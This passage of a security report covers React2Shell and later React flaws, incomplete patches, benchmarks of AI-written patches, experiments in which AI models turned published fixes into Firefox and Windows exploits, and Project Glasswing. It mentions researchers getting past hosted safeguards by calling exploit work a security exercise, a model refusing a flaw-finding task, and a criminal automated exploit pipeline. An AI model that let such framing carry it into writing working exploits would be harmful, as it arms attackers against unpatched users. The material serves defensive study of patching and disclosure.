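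Lachlan Davidson reported on 29 November that a mistake in this step let anyone on the internet run their own code on the server without logging in. According to React (2025), the team had a fix on 1 December and spent two days testing it with hosting companies before releasing it. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, soon became known as React2Shell. It has the maximum severity score of 10.0 and affected versions 19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0. Websites that supported React's server components could be vulnerable even if their programmers had written no server functions.

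Amazon's researchers reported that groups linked to China were trying to exploit the flaw within hours, and a day later the security company Palo Alto Networks confirmed that it had affected more than 30 organisations (Security Boulevard, *Exploitation Efforts Against Critical React2Shell Flaw Accelerate*, 2025). *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) recounts that a working exploit was public within 30 hours of the patch. When Jones's colleagues at the security company Darktrace put a decoy server online, attackers found it within two minutes. A hospital that waited for a monthly maintenance window on 7 December would have patched about two days after the exploit became public.

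Hosting companies added temporary filters to block the attack, but React's developers told users not to rely on them. Emergency measures can also disrupt service. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, caused a widespread outage while trying to block React2Shell, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025).

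### More flaws in the same code

Researchers who examined the patched code soon found other ways to misuse the same kind of message. One made the server loop forever, a *denial of service* that stops it from answering anyone else. Another made a server function return its own source code. React announced both on 11 December. That day, the developers found a case that their first denial-of-service fix had missed and published a second fix.

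They then described versions 19.0.3, 19.1.4 and 19.2.3 as safe, but withdrew that assurance on 26 January 2026 because researchers had found more ways to crash or overload a server. OSV's *CVE-2026-23869* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-23870* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-44907* (2026), all entries in public vulnerability databases, describe three further denial-of-service flaws that followed. React maintains several release lines at once, and the table covers 19.2, the newest affected line.

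| Announced | What an attacker could do (severity out of 10) | Affected 19.2 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Run code on the server (10.0) | 19.2.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | Hang the server (7.5) or read source code (5.3) | Up to 19.2.2 |
| 26 January 2026 | Crash or overload the server (7.5) | Up to 19.2.3 |
| 8 April 2026 | Deny service (7.5) | Up to 19.2.4 |
| 6 May 2026 | Deny service | Up to 19.2.5 |
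| 21 July 2026 | Deny service (7.5) | Up to 19.2.7 |

None of the flaws announced in December or January after React2Shell let an attacker run code. The source-code leak could reveal passwords that programmers had written into a function, but not ones the server loads when it runs. The leak was therefore much less dangerous for organisations that had already removed passwords from their code, as Azure's Green Team did.

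Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, found the leak while using an AI model to study React2Shell. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), he first asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work out from the patch what the flaw had been. When that failed, he had the model build a test server and send it malformed messages. Some responses were strange enough to investigate. OpenAI describes a week of work, but React's timeline dates his report of the leak to 3 December, so he probably found that flaw in less than a day.

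MacPherson (2025), in *Finding React vulnerabilities as part of our security work at Privy*, says the model sped up reading code and building tests, but stresses that it did not find vulnerabilities on its own. That model is now a year old, and Mozilla's experience suggests that newer ones need much less guidance.

### How often attackers return to a patched flaw

React's developers said follow-up flaws are common after a critical one and gave the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. Figures from Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, support this claim. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days that attackers were known to have exploited in 2022 by 15 June. At least nine were *variants* of already patched flaws, meaning they came from the same mistake or a closely related one. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days exploited in 2021.

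The share of zero-days that were variants was lower for the whole of 2022, at 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. If Stone's earlier count held, about 8 of the 23 zero-days from the rest of the year were variants. In 2020, the share was 25%.

These figures measure what share of the flaws that attackers used were variants. They leave out every fix that nobody got around, so they do not mean that between a quarter and a half of all fixes fail. Defenders who know about one flaw may also be better at noticing attacks on its variants, which would raise the share.

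In a newer study, *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) wrote attacks to test the official fixes for 101 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, at least one attack still worked after the fix. Some of these gaps may not matter much in practice, and the sample includes only flaws that the researchers could reproduce. But the projects themselves later closed 14 gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

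### Four ways a fix fails to last

A fix can miss part of the cause, leave the same mistake elsewhere, introduce a new flaw, or disappear in a later change.

React's fixes for its denial-of-service flaws missed part of the cause. According to Vercel's *React Server Components security update*, the first fix did not cover every type of data that a message could contain. GitLab's *CVE-2026-23864* (2026) also attributes the January flaws to incomplete fixes. The flaws announced from April onwards may also result from incomplete fixes, or they may be separate mistakes.

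Iranmanesh and colleagues give a simpler example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make the library write files outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the folder's path. But if the folder was called "letters", files in a neighbouring folder called "letters_old" also passed, because its name begins with the same characters. The developers did not correct the check until 2025.

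The pattern closest to the flaws announced on 11 December is the same mistake existing elsewhere. The fix for React2Shell worked, but other code that handled the same messages also didn't check them well enough. The match is loose because the programming errors differed. One of Stone's cases fits better, in which attackers exploited a flaw in Google's Pixel phones that repeated a known Linux bug in another part of the system.

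There is no sign that React's repair on 3 December introduced the later flaws, because the December and January ones were already present in version 19.0.0. For an invented example of a repair that does introduce a flaw, suppose the maintainer of the hospital's preview library adds the missing length check. When the check rejects a file, it releases the memory that held the file, but older code then releases the same memory again, so the repair has replaced one memory error with another.

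AI-written repairs can also contain flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) lists the most common weaknesses in security patches by AI agents, including text-matching rules that run very slowly on some inputs. An attacker can use such a rule to overload a server. The study did not compare these patches with human ones, so it doesn't show whether AI patches are worse.

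None of the React flaws is known to have come from a later change that undid a fix. This might happen in the hospital's library if a programmer tidying the code in 2028 deletes the length check because it looks redundant. It did happen in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser. Stone traced a zero-day that Apple fixed in January 2022 to a use-after-free that developers had already repaired in 2013. Their repair was thorough and covered routes that the original report did not mention, but a reorganisation that changed 95 files removed part of it in December 2016. The browser was vulnerable again for five years, though nobody knows for how much of that time attackers were exploiting the flaw.

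### Making a repair last

*Root-cause analysis* means working out which rule the program broke, as well as which input triggered the failure. For plexus-utils, the rule is that an archive may write only inside its own folder. A developer who starts from that rule is more likely to think of the neighbouring folder than one who starts from the reported archive. Three of the nine variants in Stone's count existed because developers had blocked the known attack without fully correcting the error. In one, an iPhone component checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

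Once developers understand the cause, they can search the rest of the code for the same pattern. Iranmanesh and colleagues also found the faulty folder check in other projects' official fixes, so it is worth searching other programs too. Language models can do much of the reading. If the pattern is common, a design change like Firefox's frozen prototypes may be better than many small repairs.

A *regression test* recreates the conditions that caused an old failure to check that it has not come back. WebKit's developers added one in 2013, but when Stone ran it on the vulnerable browser, nothing crashed because the test reached the flaw by a route that other protections had since closed. Of the 80 tests in the relevant folder, only five ran the function that was vulnerable again. The permanent test set in the hospital's red-team cycle could fail in the same way, so each repair needs a test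 for every route it closes, not just for the attack in the original report.

All this takes time, and Stone acknowledges that thorough patching can conflict with protecting users quickly. React's developers were probably right to release their fix after four days. The flaws they missed were much less serious than React2Shell, and if somebody else had found React2Shell during a longer embargo, every site would have been exposed.

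### Patches written by AI

AI agents can write a patch in minutes, but the usual check on it is weak. The developer reruns the original attack, and the patch passes if the attack fails. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can mislead, using the example of a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language.

When a function has many arguments, mruby's compiler should bundle them into a list, but in one situation it used the wrong limit and left them separate. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory that it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the limit. An AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported attack but not a similar one through another function. If the first argument was a real list, the program no longer crashed but silently used the wrong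 data.

Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 such tasks. They tested each patch with the original attack, then with related attacks that a fuzzer generated, and finally with harmless inputs to see whether the program still worked.

| Agent and model | Stops the original attack | Stops related attacks too | Also keeps the program working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
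| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% | 58% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96% | 70% | 42% |

About one in six of the best agent's apparently successful patches left the flaw open to a related attack. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run in the same harness, performed almost equally when their patches were tested against the original attack, although the newer model solved many more tasks.

These tasks were harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was somewhere other than where the program crashed. Newer models would probably do better. But results on well-known flaws can overstate the models' ability. In an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were so similar to the developers' own that the models had probably memorised them.

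Some patches close the flaw but break something else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash in PHP, a language for websites, that occurred when a program asked for a range between a number and an unsuitable value. One possible patch stops the crash by rejecting every mixture of numbers and text, but this breaks programs that legitimately combine the two. An administrator may respond by removing the update, which brings the flaw back.

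Le and colleagues ran AI-written patches for 112 real bugs through the tests that developers had written for their own fixes. The patches often stopped the crash but passed few of these tests, and those from newer models were only slightly better. Shen and colleagues found a larger improvement, but they used different models and tests.

An agent's own tests may not reveal the problem because, as *SecProbe* (2026) points out, an unrelated check can reject the test attack and make a failed repair appear to work. Expert reviewers are better at spotting superficial repairs, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), but there are too few of them for today's backlogs.

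### Attacking the patch before release

Iranmanesh and colleagues gave the reviewer's job to a second AI agent, which first writes a working attack on the flaw. A patching agent then changes the program until that attack fails, and the attacking agent looks for a way around the patch. Each attack that succeeds becomes a test that the next version must pass. The process can run for up to four rounds.

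A separate program runs the attacks and determines whether each agent has succeeded. It treats a test that fails to run as inconclusive, not as a blocked attack. It also prevents the attacker from weakening the program under attack and the patcher from deleting the tests.

In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got around a patch that had already stopped the original attack. It found 68 such bypasses. Some may have been the same attack in a slightly different form, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct bypass. The researchers then tested the finished patches against attacks that neither agent had seen, and compared these patches with ones an agent had written in a single attempt.

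| | Single attempt | With an attacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attacks that the official fix stops | 78% | 85% |
| Blocked attacks that the official fix misses | 42% | 63% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

An extra $1.64 is very little compared with the cost of a second emergency release. Results improved for 24 vulnerabilities but got worse for three. Four of the eight runs that reached the fourth round still produced a new bypass, so further rounds would probably have found more.

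Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger attacker might find more bypasses, and a different model would be less likely to miss the same problems as the patcher. Stone also recommends showing the planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, since they already know how to exploit it.

When a flaw is as dangerous as React2Shell, developers may have to release a narrow fix before this testing is finished. Attackers will be studying that fix. Developers can also keep trying to break the fix after release, as outside researchers did with React's, and warn users to expect another update.

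## Experiments that turned published fixes into attacks

Attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, then attack computers that still run the old version. This used to take experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. They also cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days (flaws that already had a published fix) took a month or more to exploit.

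Two experiments in 2026 tested how much of that delay remains when an AI model develops the attack. Anthropic ran its own models on individual fixes for Firefox and Windows. The research group Epoch AI used a freely downloadable model to attack complete versions of Firefox.

### Anthropic's 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six models 18 fixes for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, the model got the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the engine, one with the flaw and one without. The models had no internet access. The researchers withheld the private bug report and the developers' own regression test. A real attacker could use that test if it was published with the fix.

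The model first had to write an input that crashed the flawed copy but not the repaired one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file the engine's sandbox should have blocked. The exploit also had to fail on the repaired copy. Each model had three attempts at each task.

The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the system's source code. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all dating from after the models' training data ended. A model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the old and new versions of the program, a rough automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisory. To succeed fully, it had to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine. The researchers reran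 the exploits on a fresh machine, and another model checked for cheating.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix for the flaw behind the first exploit 18 days before it released the repaired browser. An attacker with this model could therefore have had more than two weeks to use the exploit before ordinary users could install the fix.

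The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and does not force a restart until day 11.

Microsoft's ratings were a poor guide to which patches could wait. The company had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and used at least one from the "unlikely" group to take complete control. A crash falls well short of an exploit, so this doesn't show that most of the ratings were wrong. But Microsoft based them on what human researchers could do.

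The experiment isolates the value of a patch well, because the scoring excluded exploits that relied on another flaw. Its limits mostly concern what an attacker could do with the results. The Firefox exploits took over the JavaScript engine running by itself. In the full browser, the attacker would still be inside the sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so they would not have got anyone into the hospital's network. But an intruder who had phished one employee could use such an exploit to take full control of that employee's computer.

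Anthropic also switched off its models' safeguards, and in June few people had access to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, produced only two exploits. An attacker without special access would have found the work much harder at that point.

### An open-weight model against six Firefox releases

By October, attackers no longer needed special access. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The release came about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at the short end of the lag that AISI had measured between closed and open-weight models.

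Z.ai knew the model was good at hacking. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ament and colleagues nevertheless triggered no refusals or safeguards from any company that hosted the model. They had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could just as easily describe it that way.

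The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They tested the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, GLM 5.3 could use only information that was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but would not ship until a later version. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

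GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. Its fastest success took 12 hours. The tests ran in an offline copy of a realistic environment, so no Firefox users were at risk.

| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| Source code available | Yes | No | Yes |
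| Target | JavaScript engine alone | Kernel, starting as an ordinary user | Complete browser |
| Successes | 8 of 18 patches | 8 of 21 patches | 6 of 6 releases |

The last column is not directly comparable with the other two, because Anthropic's models had to exploit a particular flaw, while GLM 5.3 could target whichever pending fix looked most useful. If a release contained ten exploitable fixes, GLM 5.3 needed to succeed with only one of them.

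The $1,000 figure also leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent on its Firefox research. The total was more than $100,000, including building the environment and preliminary testing, and the six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of it. If an attacker had to spend the other $94,000 first and then attacked every weekly release for a year, the average would be about $2,800 per release. That is still far less than the millions brokers were offering for browser exploits in 2024, although those exploits had to meet a higher standard and would probably last longer. An attacker who copied somebody else's set-up would pay much less, and Artex spread widely within a few months of its first known use in attacks.

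Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might work. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, which was due out within days. The model used against Chrome beat the other browser every time on a similar budget, so the outcome depends heavily on the target. The experiment can't show which of the many differences between the browsers was responsible.

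### How much the Firefox result owes to the patch gap

Every successful attack on the most recent versions of Firefox needed an unpublished flaw, because a fix that Mozilla had published early was not enough to break in. In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used a pending fix to work out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. The six successes therefore measure partly the patch gap and partly what an attacker can do with a zero-day.

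Suppose a release has a usable pending repair with probability *p*, and an attacker knows a way past the remaining protections with probability *q*. If the two are independent, the attack works with probability *p* × *q*. While the unpublished flaw was open, *q* was effectively 1 for anyone who knew about it, so the perfect record is mostly evidence that *p* was high. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which closed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. If attackers have a replacement for that flaw only half the time, they will succeed against at most half of the later releases, even if every release has a usable repair.

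The six results may also be less independent than they look. If the attacks reused the same unpublished flaw, one discovery contributed to several successes, and six out of six is weak evidence of how often a model could find another such flaw.

Two further experiments would separate the causes. One would give the model each release without the pending fixes. If it broke in just as often, publishing fixes early would not be the main problem. The other would repeat the original test on Firefox 159 and later versions. The fixes probably helped a good deal, because Anthropic's models could exploit a flaw within hours of seeing its fix.

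That the attack depends on an unpublished flaw is only partly reassuring, because releasing fixes faster doesn't help when nobody has written the fix. Mozilla addresses that half of the attack by searching for flaws itself.

### Attackers who read patches

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals or spies were already automating this work. Two months earlier, the group had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

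Google's analysts found a new system they called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. It connects several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, the system compares the old and new code, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held data stolen from victims, apparently including French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a government.

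Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, presents this as an intrusion that AI ran from beginning to end. That may be right, but the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data could have come from older methods. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that a configuration file described the system as a "pilot". The find is good evidence that attackers have joined the steps together, but much weaker evidence of how often the exploits work.

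Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the developers of PHP patched two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did nothing. The broken ones still waste the time of defenders, who have to find out which exploits work.

The few exploits that work can arrive very quickly. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a print management system, when the flaws became public in late August. Riley reports that security researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on models hit hundreds of organisations. In one case, the intruders took control of the Windows domain within minutes of getting in.

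Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to point models at patches than to search for zero-days, because a patch narrows down where to look. This is plausible, but patch analysis cannot explain the recent rise in exploited zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August, up from 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025.

### Finding a flaw from a rumour

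An attacker may not need the patch. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, helped to fix a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw could let a visitor read files outside the intended folder. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), he says that minutes after he proposed the fix in public, his own web server received requests that matched the flaw exactly.

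Madhavapeddy then tried the experiment mentioned earlier, in which his agents found the flaw from a rough description. Willison (2026) reports that Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. He concluded that conventional embargoes no longer give defenders extra time.

This demonstration is worrying, but it is one easy case. The flaw is a familiar kind of mistake in a fairly small library. Automated scanners try that kind of request on many websites anyway, so some of the requests may have been a coincidence. Complicated flaws are harder. Mythos Preview failed to write an exploit for 10 of Anthropic's 18 Firefox flaws even when it had the fix, and a rumour that "there is a memory error somewhere in Firefox" would help much less than the fix.

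His timeline shows a more ordinary problem, which is that the fix was public for six days before users were warned. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) records that someone reported the flaw on 11 August, the fix became public on 14 August and the advisory followed on 20 August. Between the fix and the advisory, anyone watching the source code could learn about the flaw.

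### Shorter embargoes and private fixes

The PHP developers kept their flaws secret for much longer. In the timeline quoted by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August with help from Google and OpenAI models. Within two days it confirmed that the flaw let strangers run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress, and it reported its findings on 24 August. The PHP team took 28 days to acknowledge the reports and 58 days to release patches, which came out on 21 October. Anyone with similar models could have made the same discovery in the meantime.

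React's developers released a fix for a comparable flaw in four days, though they then had to release several more repairs. Four weeks of silence before work starts is hard to justify for a flaw as dangerous as PHP's. Fixing that delay requires more people to handle reports as well as an earlier deadline.

Developers can also keep the fix private until the repaired version is ready, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This would have removed the six-day gap in the OCaml case. Madhavapeddy's proposals include private development and continuous releases, according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog.

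Fewer people review a fix developed in secret, though. Volunteers normally see a proposed change before it ships, and some of them notice mistakes or test it on unusual systems. Even with open review, many official fixes are incomplete. A large project can run private tests on its own machines, but a small one may depend on public services and on contributors it has never met. Some companies and users will also hear about the flaw before others, so someone has to decide whom to trust.

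Keeping a fix private until its release can stop attackers from studying it before users can install it, but doesn't protect users who have yet to install it after the release. In the Windows experiments, Mythos Preview could exploit flaws by comparing the compiled programs from before and after a fix, even though Microsoft keeps its source code private.

Ament and colleagues also suggest not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them, because a single batch of repairs could reveal a complete attack. This is harder to recommend because delaying a repair leaves open a known flaw that somebody else may find. If developers have to separate the repairs, they should generally start with the one that blocks the most attacks.

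### Weekly releases and automatic updates

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose a browser has a new release every *C* days, developers publish fixes at random times between releases, and each fix goes into the next one. If an attacker needs *t* days to write an exploit, and *t* is less than *C*, then the average time for which the attacker can use it before the repaired version comes out is

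(*C* − *t*)² / 2*C*.

If the exploit takes two days, this is about 12 days when releases come every four weeks and 1.8 days when they come weekly. Releasing every two days would bring it down to zero. If the exploit takes only 12 hours, GLM 5.3's fastest time, the weekly figure rises to three days.

Moving from monthly to weekly releases therefore removes most of the exposure in the model. In practice, fixes often miss the next release because they go through test versions first. The median wait in Anthropic's Firefox sample was 19 days, although Mozilla has since sped up its smaller updates. Ament and colleagues recommend moving fixes out of the test versions sooner, which may now matter more than releasing more often.

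The repaired version then has to reach users. Firefox downloads updates in the background but needs a restart to install them, and many people leave a browser open for days. Automatic updates with a forced restart are quicker, and Microsoft can install some urgent Windows patches without a restart. Home users have little reason to choose a slower method for their browsers.

An organisation has more to lose from a bad update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested update has a 2% chance of breaking the hospital's portal, which would cost $50,000. Testing that catches every problem saves $1,000 on average. If the unpatched portal has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a successful attack costing $2 million, each day of waiting costs $200 on average, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than five days. If AI makes a successful attack ten times as likely, each day costs $2,000, and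 testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than half a day.

The hospital can also install the update on a few machines first and continue automatically if they still work after an hour. This catches obvious failures but not a fault that appears only during the monthly billing run. A quick way to restore the old version is therefore almost as useful as the test, though restoring it also brings back the flaw. Fast installation also spreads malicious code sooner if an attacker has compromised the supplier.

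Even a willing administrator may not know that an update is urgent. According to Willison, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he has to release security fixes without one. An attacker who reads the code doesn't need an identifier, but a scanner that depends on the CVE catalogue may not flag the update without it.

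### Machines that have to wait

Some machines cannot be patched on any of these schedules. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controls, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which may allow maintenance only at set times or run software that only the manufacturer can change. As exploits get cheaper, attackers have more reason to target such equipment.

*Virtual patching* can help for a while. The hospital puts a filter in front of the vulnerable machine that blocks requests resembling the attack. The filter takes minutes to install and does not alter the machine, but an attacker may find a form of the request that gets past it. If the hospital can manage without the vulnerable feature, switching it off might be better.

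Segmentation is more dependable because it does not require knowing what the attack looks like. If the hospital's scanner can connect only to one image archive and one maintenance computer, an intruder on any other machine cannot reach it even with a perfect exploit. Against flaws like the 21 in Anthropic's Windows test, which attackers can use only if they already have some access to the machine, it also helps to limit who can log in and which programs may run.

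These measures can also allow more time for testing. In the example above, if segmentation reduced the cost of a successful attack from $2 million to $200,000, each day of waiting would again cost $200, and the hospital could again justify almost five days of tests. This works only if the barriers hold, so the hospital should update the archive and the maintenance computer as soon as patches come out.

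Manufacturers can do more than their customers to secure the next generation of equipment. Xiao and colleagues recommend memory-safe languages such as Rust and protections that block whole classes of exploit. A scanner built that way would still have flaws, but attackers could turn fewer of its patches into working exploits.

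## Project Glasswing: flaws found faster than they are fixed

Attackers gain less from writing exploits quickly if defenders have already searched the same software with a stronger model. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed.

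### Early access for selected defenders

About 50 organisations took part at first. By early June, when Anthropic began to admit more, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in their own code, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it wanted trusted defenders to have a head start before malicious users had a similar tool, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

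Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity, companies can apply for their staff, and an invited group gets models with fewer restrictions. By April OpenAI was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software, Pesoli and colleagues report. In June OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

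OpenAI therefore began with much wider access than Anthropic, but their access policies have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of approved customers.

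### 37,966 candidates and a few hundred repairs

Anthropic also searched open-source projects for flaws itself, and it publishes the results on a dashboard and in a ledger. The partners' 10,000 flaws appear to be a different count. The table gives the figures for 2 November from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November.

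| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside experts reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 217 |
| Fixed, according to the later tally | 629 |

Most of the candidates are unconfirmed. Between 26 August and 2 November, reviewers checked about 20 a day. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, and the models were producing new candidates roughly ten times as fast as reviewers could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human capacity to check findings is the bottleneck.

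The share of reviewed candidates that were valid rose from 91.4% to 94.2% over the same period. The number of valid findings rose by 1,433, but the number of reviewed candidates rose by only 1,368. New reviews alone can't account for that difference, so Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or its way of counting.

The figure of 217 fixes got the most attention. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security data company VulnCheck, called it "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure in the trade press. It understates what early access achieved. Garrity has traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic's finds, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by the same model in one Firefox release. The later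 tally of 629 fixes covers the same 5,087 reported flaws, so Anthropic probably counts fixes differently in the two tallies.

Even 629 is only an eighth of the flaws reported. Some of the rest may have been fixed under someone else's report, since the number of duplicates listed in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 by November. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when the company recorded the duplicates. None of these counts measures how many users have installed a fix.

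VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. The low count is weak evidence for that doubt. Pesoli and colleagues cite an earlier VulnCheck estimate that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws catalogued in 2025 by the end of that year, so two in 442 is not far from normal. Exploitation should also be rare if defenders repair flaws before attackers learn of them.

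### The work that reaches maintainers

A maintainer who receives a plausible report has to understand unfamiliar code, work out whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions are affected and try to reproduce the failure. If the flaw is real, the maintainer also has to assess the side effects of a patch, prepare a release and warn the projects that depend on it. Many open-source maintainers do this work unpaid on nights and weekends, whereas companies pay their security staff to do it.

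Anthropic's reports used to reach maintainers only after human review. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans the code of projects that sign up and sends them the findings without that review. One of the projects is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, by November curl's maintainers had judged that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine.

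If each of the 25 assessed reports took two hours, the maintainers spent 50 hours and confirmed six minor flaws. VulnCheck thinks curl's experience casts doubt on the 94.2% rate, but that rate describes findings that people had selected and checked. A rejected report may also describe a real bug that isn't a security problem, as about 90 of Anthropic's first 112 Firefox reports did. Curl's experience is better evidence that human review was valuable, and maintainers now have to do that review themselves. One project can't show how common curl's experience is.

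Maintainers will also have less time to fix flaws before they become public. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

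Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. That is persuasive, but a deadline doesn't provide people to fix the flaws. The PHP flaws took 58 days to patch, so under a strict 30-day rule their details would have been public for four weeks before users had a fix.

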